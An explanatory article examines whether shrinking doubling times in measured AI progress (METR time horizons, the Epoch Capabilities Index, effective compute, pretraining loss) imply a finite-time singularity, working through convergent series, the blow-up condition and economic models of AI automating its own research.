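# Shrinking doubling times in AI progress: whether they imply a singularity, and what extrapolating growth curves can show

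## Doubling times, the word "singularity" and the ways AI progress is measured

Several measures of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) have been doubling in ever shorter times. Growth with shrinking doubling times can become infinite by some date, but it doesn't have to. Some of the simplest equations for accelerating growth do reach infinity at a fixed date, and some people have read them as forecasts. Other equations describe growth that speeds up forever but is still finite on every date. Mathematics can distinguish the two kinds of equation, but it is harder to determine whether a few years of measurements can show which kind AI is following, if either.

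In November 2026, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from OpenAI's own figures, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that the company's models had improved at predicting unseen computer code about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Earlier that month METR, the nonprofit evaluator that published their analysis, released a study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

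### Doubling time and the logarithmic plot

The doubling time of a quantity is how long it takes to double. In exponential growth, the doubling time never changes. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every 12 months reaches 2 after one year, 4 after two and 16 after four. Now suppose that the four doublings take 12, 9, 7 and 6 months instead.

| Level reached | Month, if every doubling takes 12 months | Month, if doublings take 12, 9, 7 and 6 months |
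|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 24 | 21 |
| 8 | 36 | 28 |
| 16 | 48 | 34 |

On ordinary axes, both columns curve upward and are hard to tell apart by eye. A logarithmic plot makes the difference visible. Its vertical axis gives equal space to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 8 to 16. Exponential growth becomes a straight line, which is steeper when the doubling time is shorter. If the doubling time shrinks, each doubling takes up the same height but less width, so the line bends upward.

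An upward bend on a logarithmic plot doesn't show whether growth will keep accelerating. After doublings of 12, 9, 7 and 6 months, the next might take five months. It and every later doubling might also take six, in which case the line would straighten again and growth would only have moved from one exponential to a faster one. Growth is superexponential if it eventually overtakes every exponential, and even then it reaches infinity by a definite date only if the doubling times shrink fast enough.

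*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the length of task AI systems could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or slightly more than tripled each year. It also reported that the trend may have accelerated since 2024. On a logarithmic plot, the trend is a straight line with a possible upward bend near its right-hand end, where there are the fewest points to judge it by.

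### Three meanings of "singularity"

People who discuss a coming "singularity" are often talking about different things.

The kind of mathematical singularity relevant here is a point at which the value given by an equation becomes infinite. For example, 1 divided by the number of years left until the start of 2030 is 1 a year beforehand, 12 a month beforehand and about 365 a day beforehand, and it passes every finite number before 2030 begins. On a graph, the curve gets ever closer to a vertical line at that date, called a vertical asymptote, but never crosses it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses "singularity" only in this sense, to mean that a model of how AI capability changes over time has a vertical asymptote at a particular future moment. The fuller name is a finite-time singularity, because it occurs at a definite date.

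The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a different idea in the 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits the paper with the concept later called the technological singularity. But the passage contains no equation or growth rate. Ord notes that even the repeated process, in which each AI system builds a successor better than itself at building AI systems, is only implicit. Good's argument does not require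 the steps to speed up, and it would still hold if the improvements eventually ran out.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" its popular meaning. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would be created within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because it would be "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote that science-fiction writers had met this problem first. They had once been able to set their wilder fantasies millions of years ahead, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future" much closer to the present.

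Vinge had predecessors. The mathematician Stan Ulam recalled a conversation in the 1950s in which John von Neumann spoke of ever accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. Vinge also quoted Good at length, including Good's judgement that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, but complained that Good had not followed the idea to its most disturbing consequences.

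Vinge's singularity is a limit on foresight, which doesn't require any quantity to become infinite. He called the change "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", and strictly exponential growth never becomes infinite. His link to the mathematics is a passing remark that greater intelligence would create still greater intelligence "on a still-shorter time scale", which describes a shrinking doubling time or something close to it.

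Only the mathematical meaning of "singularity" concerns the shape of a growth curve, so it is the one that data on doubling times can test. It is less closely connected to Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's wall than the shared word suggests, and any inference from it to either of them needs a separate argument. Ord describes how AI progress could be dangerous without an asymptote. If AI only made research permanently ten times faster, the world would get a decade of human-speed progress every year, but the underlying curve would keep the same shape.

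In August 2026 Ord said he was not sure that anyone working in the field expects a literal infinity. Modellers typically believe that their equation will stop matching reality before the date at which it reaches infinity, because some limit that was negligible at the start will have come to dominate. Exponential models have the same weakness and are useful anyway. Bacteria in a dish, for example, multiply exponentially only until they run short of food, but an exponential still describes their growth in the early hours.

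The disputed claim is therefore that a curve heading for a vertical asymptote might fit a substantial part of the path better than equally simple alternatives. This is a weaker claim than "AI will become infinitely capable in such a year", but still a large one. If the plateau lay many orders of magnitude above the starting point, the curve could fit for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of ability. Ord compares this with physics, where a singularity in a model often marks where the model must break down and something not yet modelled takes over. This resembles Vinge's idea of a point where old models must be discarded, except that one equation fails rather than human foresight in general.

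### Four measures of progress

A quantity can meaningfully double only on a scale with a true zero, which is why twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten. Of the four measures used most in the debate about AI's doubling times, time horizon and effective compute can double. The Epoch Capabilities Index and pretraining loss cannot, so for them acceleration has to mean a steeper slope.

When people talk about doubling times in AI, most have in mind METR's measure, the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI system completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.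 An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people need, and reads off the task length at which that chance is 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, which is the opening example in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026).

A doubling of the time horizon, say from two hours to four, means that the system now has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person twice as long. The hours measure human working time, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, so a doubling does not mean that the system can work unattended for twice as long. The chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and was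 inconsistent on the rest. METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

Measurement is hardest for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the second half of its title says the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

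The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores on 41 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single number for each model. It uses statistical methods from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, so that a model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The scale has no maximum, and the size of a point is arbitrary, because Epoch AI chose to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. More recently, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

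The zero point of the ECI scale is arbitrary, so a model with an ECI of 160 is not twice as capable as one with 80. How much a given ECI gain raises a model's score depends on the benchmark. Between 145 and 150, the expected score rises from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which is equally difficult but separates models more sharply. By Epoch AI's formula, doubling the odds of success takes about nine points on WeirdML and a little over three on ARC-AGI.

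ECI scores can be roughly converted to METR's time horizons. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points seemed to correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. If that rate still held, which is not a safe assumption, the 16 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra would amount to about three doublings. A straight line in ECI can therefore accompany exponential growth in time horizon, and a steepening ECI line corresponds to an upward bend in a logarithmic plot of time horizon. Anthropic's internal version, AECI, adds hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to the notes page *Epoch AI*.

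Effective compute measures what goes into a model rather than how the model performs on tests. It is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a laboratory's methods need only a quarter of the operations that an older method needed for the same result, each operation counts as four of the older method's. A doubling can come from using twice as many operations, from algorithms that need half as many for the same result, or from a combination of the two.

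*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thought that efficiency gains made up a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research, so counting chips alone would miss them. Efficiency also appeals to people who model AI improving itself, because they don't have to put a number on intelligence. As Ord explains, the amount of AI labour available for research is the computing power devoted to it multiplied by how efficiently the AI runs. But effective compute can't be measured directly, so someone has to estimate how much computing the old methods would have needed to match the new result.

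Pretraining is the long first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict the next piece of text, or token, across a vast body of writing and code. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average, over every token in the test text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token. It is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

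OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to adopt this as a common measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most other AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. According to the news site overfeed.news, in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Converted to probabilities, these figures mean that the typical chance a model gave to the correct next token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% for the later model.

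"Doubling" has no natural meaning for loss, which falls and cannot go below zero, and halving it is not a particular milestone. Analysts talk about how much the loss drops in a year, and they call a bigger yearly drop acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that the values also depend on the test data and on how a model cuts text into tokens, which makes it hard to compare different companies' figures.

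Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, which can be a great deal. Mowshowitz observes that, by OpenAI's figures, pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the company's models became far more capable by other means. Lorica (2026) gives a clearer example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference was due to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

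## When shrinking doubling times add up to a finite date

If a quantity can keep doubling, as effective compute can, whether it reaches infinity at a definite date depends on the sum of all its doubling times, continued without end. If the sum is finite, the quantity passes every finite level before that much time has elapsed, and its curve has a vertical asymptote. If the sum is infinite, the quantity is finite on every date, however fast it grows.

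Infinitely many positive numbers can have a finite sum. Half a metre plus a quarter plus an eighth, and so on, never comes to more than a metre. But numbers that shrink towards zero don't always have a finite sum.

### Three sequences that begin with a four-month doubling

Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, so the next two take 3.6 and 3.24 months. Let S be the total time for the infinite sequence of doublings. The doublings after the first take 0.9S in total, because each is 10% shorter than the one before it. So S = 4 + 0.9S, which gives S = 4/(1 - 0.9) = 40 months. The quantity grows about a thousandfold in the first 26 months. After 50 doublings, about six days remain before the asymptote at 40 months, and after 100 doublings, about three-quarters of an hour remains.

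At the end of any doubling, the time remaining until the singularity is ten times the length of the next doubling. If we knew that the 10% rule would hold, we could therefore work out the date of the singularity from a single doubling time. But the date is sensitive to the percentage. If each doubling were 5% shorter than the last, the total would be 80 months, and at 1% it would be 400 months.

If the nth doubling instead takes 4/n months, the doubling times are 4, 2, 1.33, 1 and so on. They fall much faster at first, but their sum has no limit. The third and fourth doublings together take more than two months, as do the next four, the next eight, the next sixteen, and so on without end, so the doublings continue past any date. Nicole Oresme used this argument in about 1350 to show that the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, has no finite sum.

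The harmonic series grows very slowly. Its sum first reaches 10 at the 12,367th term, according to entry *A004080* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. So 12,366 doublings fit into the first 40 months, enough to multiply the starting quantity by a number with more than 3,700 digits, and growth continues in month 41.

If the nth doubling takes 4/n^2 months instead, the first four take 4, 1, 0.44 and 0.25 months. Leonhard Euler showed in 1734 that the infinite sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... equals pi squared divided by six, or about 1.645. All the doublings together therefore take about 6.6 months.

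| Length of the nth doubling | Months to grow 8-fold | Months to grow about 1,000-fold | Months to grow about a million-fold | Sum of all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months every time | 12 | 40 | 80 | No limit |
| 10% shorter each time | 10.8 | 26.1 | 35.1 | 40 months |
| 4/n months | 7.3 | 11.7 | 14.4 | No limit |
| 4/n^2 months | 5.4 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 6.6 months |

The sequence with 10% shorter doublings has a singularity and the 4/n sequence doesn't, but the 4/n sequence reaches every level in the table much sooner. It stays ahead for more than 12,000 doublings, until the 10% sequence overtakes it just before month 40. So knowing whether a sequence has a singularity is little help in predicting how soon it will reach a particular level. For someone who wants to know when AI will be a thousand times better on some measure, the lengths of the next ten doublings matter more than whether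 the infinite sum converges.

### Growth in continuous time

Modellers usually describe growth with a differential equation, which gives the speed of growth at each level. The commonest one in this debate is

dA/dt = kA^p.

Here A is the growing quantity, dA/dt is the rate at which it increases, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The growth exponent p determines how strongly that rate depends on A, so doubling A multiplies the rate by 2^p. Whether AI's help with AI research could push p above 1 is an empirical question, but the consequences of each value of p follow exactly from the equation.

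If p is 1, the solution is ordinary exponential growth, A = A0 e^(kt), where A0 is the starting level and e is about 2.718. The doubling time is about 0.693/k at every level. For any other p, we can put everything that involves A on one side of the equation and integrate. The result is

A^(1-p) = A0^(1-p) + (1 - p)kt.

If p is below 1, the right-hand side increases forever at a steady rate, and A grows like a power of time. For example, A grows roughly as the square of time when p is 1/2, and in a straight line when p is 0. Whenever p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

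If p is above 1, then 1 - p is negative, and the right-hand side falls at a steady rate until it hits zero. The left-hand side is now 1 divided by a positive power of A, and it can only approach zero if A grows without limit. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the date of the singularity:

t* = 1/((p - 1) k A0^(p-1)).

This is hyperbolic growth. When p is 2, the solution is A = 1/(k(t* - t)). For other values of p, A is proportional to (1/(t* - t))^(1/(p - 1)).

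Kendiukhov (2020) derives the same waiting time in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*. The formula holds for any starting level of A, so it also gives the time remaining once A has reached that level. Each time A doubles, the time remaining is multiplied by 2^(1-p). A doubling time is the difference between the time remaining at the start and at the end of the doubling, so each doubling time is also 2^(1-p) times the previous one. Doubling times therefore shrink by a fixed percentage and add up to a finite total, as in the sum that came to 40 months.

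Each doubling is 10% shorter than the last when 2^(1-p) = 0.9, which gives an exponent p of about 1.15. Forecasters who assume doublings that shrink by 10%, as in the AI 2027 timelines model, are in effect assuming this exponent. The curve still has an asymptote at a finite date, even though p is close to 1 and A's percentage growth rate rises by only about 40% when A grows tenfold.

An exponent of 2 halves the doubling time at each doubling. Ord gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AIs taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of computer speed took two years, the AIs would then run twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, half a year for the one after, and so on. The whole infinite series of doublings would take four years.

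In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) looks at exponents close to 1. Moravec writes the exponent as (n+1)/n and sets both the starting level and k to 1. The solution is (n/(n - t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. An exponent of 2 therefore puts the singularity at time 1, and an exponent of 1.01 puts it at time 100. The singularity moves later as the exponent gets closer to 1, but it disappears only when the exponent is exactly 1. Moravec had been surprised that an exponent of 2 produced a singularity at all.

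So in equations of this form, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Anyone who assumes this form and then observes shrinking doubling times has to conclude that a singularity lies ahead, but that conclusion comes partly from the data and partly from the choice of equation.

### The blow-up condition

There is no general reason why AI progress should follow a power of A. Ord therefore considers dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any rule that assigns a speed of growth to each level of A. At level A, climbing a small further step dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up the times for all the steps from the starting level to infinity gives

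t* = the integral of dA/f(A) from A0 to infinity.

If the integral is finite, A becomes infinite at that time. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. It also requires f to be positive at every level above the starting one, because otherwise A would stop rising at a finite level.

W. F. Osgood published this integral test in 1898, according to *An Osgood's criterion for a semilinear stochastic differential equation* (León, Peralta and Villa-Morales, 2014). Mathematicians still use it as a standard tool, as Ichida (2026) does in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*. It is equivalent to the test on doubling times, because if we cut the integral at A0, 2A0, 4A0 and so on, each piece is the time one doubling takes.

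*Numerical integration of blow-up problems on the basis of non-local transformations* (2017) gives two quicker checks that settle most cases. If f never falls as A rises, a singularity requires f(A)/A, the growth rate relative to size, to increase without limit. If f grows at least as fast as A raised to some power greater than 1, even 1.001, a singularity is certain. The checks don't settle cases where f outgrows A but eventually falls behind every higher power of A.

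One of these is A log A, where log is the natural logarithm. If u = log A, then du/dt is (dA/dt)/A, so dA/dt = A log A gives du/dt = u. The logarithm therefore grows exponentially, and A grows double-exponentially, as A0^(e^t) for a starting level A0 above 1. A overtakes every exponential but is finite on every date. Its doubling times shrink like the 4/n sequence. Going from 2^10 to 2^11 takes about a tenth of a unit of time, and going from 2^100 to 2^101 takes about a hundredth.

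Squaring the logarithm gives dA/dt = A(log A)^2. With u = log A, this becomes du/dt = u^2, the hyperbolic equation with an exponent of 2. Both log A and A therefore become infinite at the same finite date. The nth doubling time shrinks roughly as 1/n^2.

The table gives the growth that results from different choices of f, leaving out constants. Most cases come from a longer table by Ord.

| f(A) | A(t) grows like | Successive doubling times | Singularity? |
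|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | t | Each twice as long as the last | No |
| Square root of A | t^2 | Each about 41% longer | No |
| A | e^t | All equal | No |
| A log A | e^(e^t) | Shrink roughly as 1/n | No |
| A(log A)^2 | e^(1/(t* - t)) | Shrink roughly as 1/n^2 | Yes |
| A^1.15 | 1/(t* - t)^6.7 | Each about 10% shorter | Yes |
| A^2 | 1/(t* - t) | Each half as long | Yes |
| e^A | -log(t* - t) | Shrink by more than any fixed percentage | Yes |

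A very small change to a growth equation can introduce a singularity. Growth at the rate A log A has none, but squaring the logarithm produces one, and so does raising it to the power 1.01. When A is one million, A(log A)^1.01 is less than 3% larger than A log A.

The equation with a singularity also doesn't have to give faster growth over the range that matters. Growth at a rate of A^1.15 leads to a singularity and growth at a rate of A log A does not, but A log A is larger at every level of A from about 3.3 to about 460 million, a range of roughly eight orders of magnitude.

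Moravec explored this border in 2003 with algebra software. A growth rate of x(1 + log x) gave a double exponential, and squaring the factor (1 + log x) brought back the singularity. Instead of squaring it, multiplying by another factor, built from the logarithm of the logarithm, gave a triple exponential, but raising that new factor to a power above 1 produced a singularity again. The pattern continues indefinitely. Kendiukhov writes that "there is no boundary function" with which to compare all the others.

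Other changes to f don't affect whether there is a singularity. Doubling f everywhere only halves the wait, and Ord notes that adding a small constant or a slight wobble doesn't usually matter either, unless it makes f zero or negative somewhere. Whether there is a singularity depends on how f behaves at ever higher levels of A. This analysis assumes that growth is continuous, and a singularity is harder to get if progress comes in separate steps.

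Singular growth can also look very different from a hyperbola. Near the critical date, A rises above any hyperbola when dA/dt = A(log A)^2, but stays below any hyperbola when dA/dt = e^A. Under the second equation, if A starts at zero and time is measured in years, A reaches infinity after exactly one year, yet one minute earlier it is still only about 13.

### Monthly growth of 10%, 20% and 30%

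Suppose that some measure of AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Ord gives this as an example of a pattern that people might mistake for the approach to a singularity. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the growth would be superexponential.

Treated as continuous growth rates that increase steadily with time, the percentages give a relative growth rate of 0.1t after t months. Integrating this rate gives log A = 0.05t^2, so A grows as e^(0.05t^2), which is finite for every t. A grows about 1,300-fold in one year and by a factor of about three trillion in two. Treating the percentages as ordinary month-on-month increases gives slower growth, about 310-fold after a year, and also produces no asymptote.

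On the continuous reading, the first doubling takes about 3.7 months, the second 1.5 and the third 1.2. The tenth takes 0.6 months and the hundredth less than 0.2. The doubling times shrink towards zero, but only about as fast as 1/√n, which is slower than the 4/n sequence.

A singularity requires the growth rate to become infinite by a definite date. A rate that rises by ten percentage points a month never becomes infinite, and neither does one that doubles every month, from 10% to 20% to 40% to 80%, which would produce double-exponential growth.

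### Kurzweil's case for A log A

Economists call exponential growth a knife-edge case of dA/dt = kA^p, because p would have to be exactly 1. On that view, dA/dt proportional to A log A looks even less likely. Ord replies that this assumes dA/dt is proportional to a power of A. If we don't know how dA/dt depends on A, we can give A log A some probability of its own.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist most closely associated with the technological singularity, considered a mathematical singularity unlikely. As Ord recounts it, in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec about the mathematics of the singularity, Kurzweil thought A log A likelier than powers above 1 because it avoided the vertical asymptote. He found it hard to explain how one could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

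The limits of a finite world don't favour either equation, because double-exponential growth would exceed them too. If A starts at 10, its logarithm needs to double only seven times for A to pass 10^100, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Kurzweil also argued for a mechanism that Ord worked out independently before discovering the exchange. Suppose that each AI researcher contributes a little more when there are more of them, because they benefit slightly from one another's results. If there are A researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to log A, the total is proportional to A log A. Ord finds this plausible but fragile. If good ideas become harder to find, or if researchers duplicate each other's work, growth could easily fall outside the narrow range between exponential and singular.

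In *the law of accelerating returns* (2001), Kurzweil described historical technological progress as "double" exponential growth, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. A 2011 abstract, *singularity as phase transition*, reports a test of this idea on six historical trends in storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. Ordinary exponential growth failed the statistical tests in all six, and a hyperbola with a finite-time singularity fitted better than Kurzweil's double exponential in most of them. This is some evidence against the double exponential, but a majority of six series is weak evidence for choosing between two curves that can look alike for a long time.

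### Why a finite record can't settle it

If five doublings took 4, 3.6, 3.2, 2.9 and 2.6 months, the 10% rule, under which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, would fit them well. But a rule under which the nth doubling takes 36/(n + 8) months gives 4, 3.6, 3.3, 3.0 and 2.8. Over these five doublings, a 32-fold increase, the dates the two rules give for each doubling differ by at most about eight days. The quantity becomes infinite in month 40 under the 10% rule, whereas under the other it has doubled 17 times by then and always stays finite, because its doubling times are proportional to terms of the harmonic series, whose sum grows without limit.

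Better measurements would help separate these two rules, but even perfect ones couldn't distinguish between all the possible continuations. The blow-up condition depends on f at every level up to infinity, and data exist only for the levels AI has already reached. Whatever f has been so far, it could grow in proportion to A at higher levels, which gives no singularity, or in proportion to A^2, which gives one. Slow growth at today's levels wouldn't rule out a singularity either, since f could rise steeply later. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the form of f, nobody can confirm or exclude an explosion from measurements over a limited range.

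Past data would be even less useful if the equation governing progress changed. In Kendiukhov's model, progress is exponential while human engineers drive it, and a different equation applies once AI is the better engineer. The growth rate during the human phase is compatible with any equation for the next phase. Kendiukhov hopes the transition would be gradual enough for early signs of the new equation to appear in the data.

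Random variation also makes the date harder to predict. Kendiukhov simulated hyperbolic growth in a quantity A, with an exponent of 2 and random shocks that became larger as A grew. Without the shocks, A exploded after 25 periods. With them, the explosion came anywhere between 25 and 200 periods, and some runs ended without one. Larger shocks also made the hyperbolic curves look exponential.

Kendiukhov adds that nobody could make the opposite mistake of taking an exponential for a hyperbola. This seems too strong, at least for short records, because a few chance jumps near the end can make an exponential bend upwards on a logarithmic plot.

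Random shocks can even prevent the singularity. León and colleagues analyse an equation in which A, without shocks, grows at a rate equal to half its square and is certain to become infinite. When they add random shocks proportional to A, there is some chance that A never becomes infinite.

Measurements of A and its growth can still be used to estimate a local exponent, which is the percentage by which the speed of growth rises when A rises by 1% (economists call this an elasticity). For a true power law, the local exponent is the same everywhere. If the speed of growth is A log A, the local exponent is 1 + 1/log A, which is always above 1 but falls towards it as A grows, from about 1.15 when A is 800 to about 1.07 when A is a million. An observer who only had data from near 800 would conclude that each doubling was about 10% shorter than the last and might predict a singularity. About ten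 doublings later, the estimated exponent would be only half as far above 1.

Ord accordingly treats a local exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against, and recommends also watching how the exponent changes. But near the border between the two outcomes, tiny differences in f lead to completely different futures, and measurements of AI capability are rough and noisy. If the estimates are close to the border, Ord expects it to be extremely hard to tell from data which side AI is on.

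## How AI that does AI research could shorten its own doubling time

Growth data can't settle whether p is above 1, so people who expect a singularity usually argue from a mechanism. Better AI can do more AI research, which produces better AI sooner. Early examples are small. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that runs on language models, found algorithmic improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. Each such improvement lets AI do more research, but it also leaves fewer easy improvements to find. Doubling times shrink only if the first effect outweighs the second.

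### Jones's equation with AI researchers in it

Most models of this loop start from an equation for the growth of ideas that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the notation Ord uses, it is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1-β).

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is how productive each researcher is. Lambda (λ), which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the pace, because they get in one another's way and some make the same discoveries. Beta (β), which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once A has quadrupled, the same researchers need twice as long to double it again.

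With a fixed number of researchers, the growth exponent is 1 - β, which is below 1, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Jones explained steady exponential growth by proposing that technology had allowed the population to grow exponentially, and the number of researchers had grown with it.

AI could supply the extra researchers much faster. Suppose AI systems can do research as well as people can, and let A be the efficiency with which they run. The amount of research labour is then the computing power devoted to research, C, multiplied by A. Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives

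dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ-β).

If C stays fixed, this is the familiar equation dA/dt = kA^p, with k = δC^λ and

p = 1 + λ - β.

When efficiency A doubles, the AI workforce doubles too, which makes research 2^λ times faster. But new ideas also get harder to find, so the next doubling takes 2^β times as much work. Doubling times therefore shrink exactly when λ is larger than β, which means the returns ratio r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, doubling the effort produces more than twice as many AI researchers, who can then more than double the effort again.

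Solomonoff and Moravec made the same substitution decades ago. Solomonoff's series, in which each doubling time is half the previous one, is the extreme case where no effort is duplicated (λ = 1) and ideas don't get harder to find (β = 0). If β is positive, the doubling times shrink by less than half each time.

Whether doubling times shrink or lengthen depends on r, but how fast they change depends on the difference between λ and β. The values in this table are only illustrations.

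| λ | β | r | p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.7 | 23% longer | 30 months |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | Same length | 10 months |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 7% shorter | 7.5 months |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 months |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 1.4 | 24% shorter | 3.9 months |

In this derivation, A rises because the same chips can run more AI researchers, not because those researchers become more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion, and points out that nobody has yet modelled an intelligence explosion. He treats the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more productive. But this holds only if labour is what limits research.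 Otherwise, the real process could be slower than the model.

### Estimating r

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson argue that fully automating AI research could set off runaway progress in software, even without more chips. Their case depends heavily on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers have to infer r from past progress.

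The usual way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In Jones's equation, efficiency A grows at a percentage rate of δL^λ/A^β, where L is research effort. This rate stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. So if both grow steadily, the growth rate of A divided by that of L equals λ/β, which is r.

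In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make a rough calculation of this kind for the leading AI companies. They count research effort as a mix of staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, which puts r at 1, on the border.

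Small changes in the inputs would move the estimate of r above or below 1. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of efficiency growth that range from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining at small scale, to tenfold a year, for the whole process of building a model. If effort tripled each year, r would be about 0.4 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end. The growth rate of effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing much faster than before, efficiency must also grow much faster to keep r at 1.

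Other estimates also fall on both sides of 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) present estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, all with substantial probability on values above 1. But they consider the data weak and the models misspecified, and would rather run targeted experiments than refine the historical estimates. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that detailed records of software research over time are rare. It also warns that the simple model can overstate the case for a singularity when progress in one field depends partly on software progress in other fields.

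### What harder ideas do and don't rule out

Doubters often begin with β. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and those that remain are shrewder and live deeper. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%.

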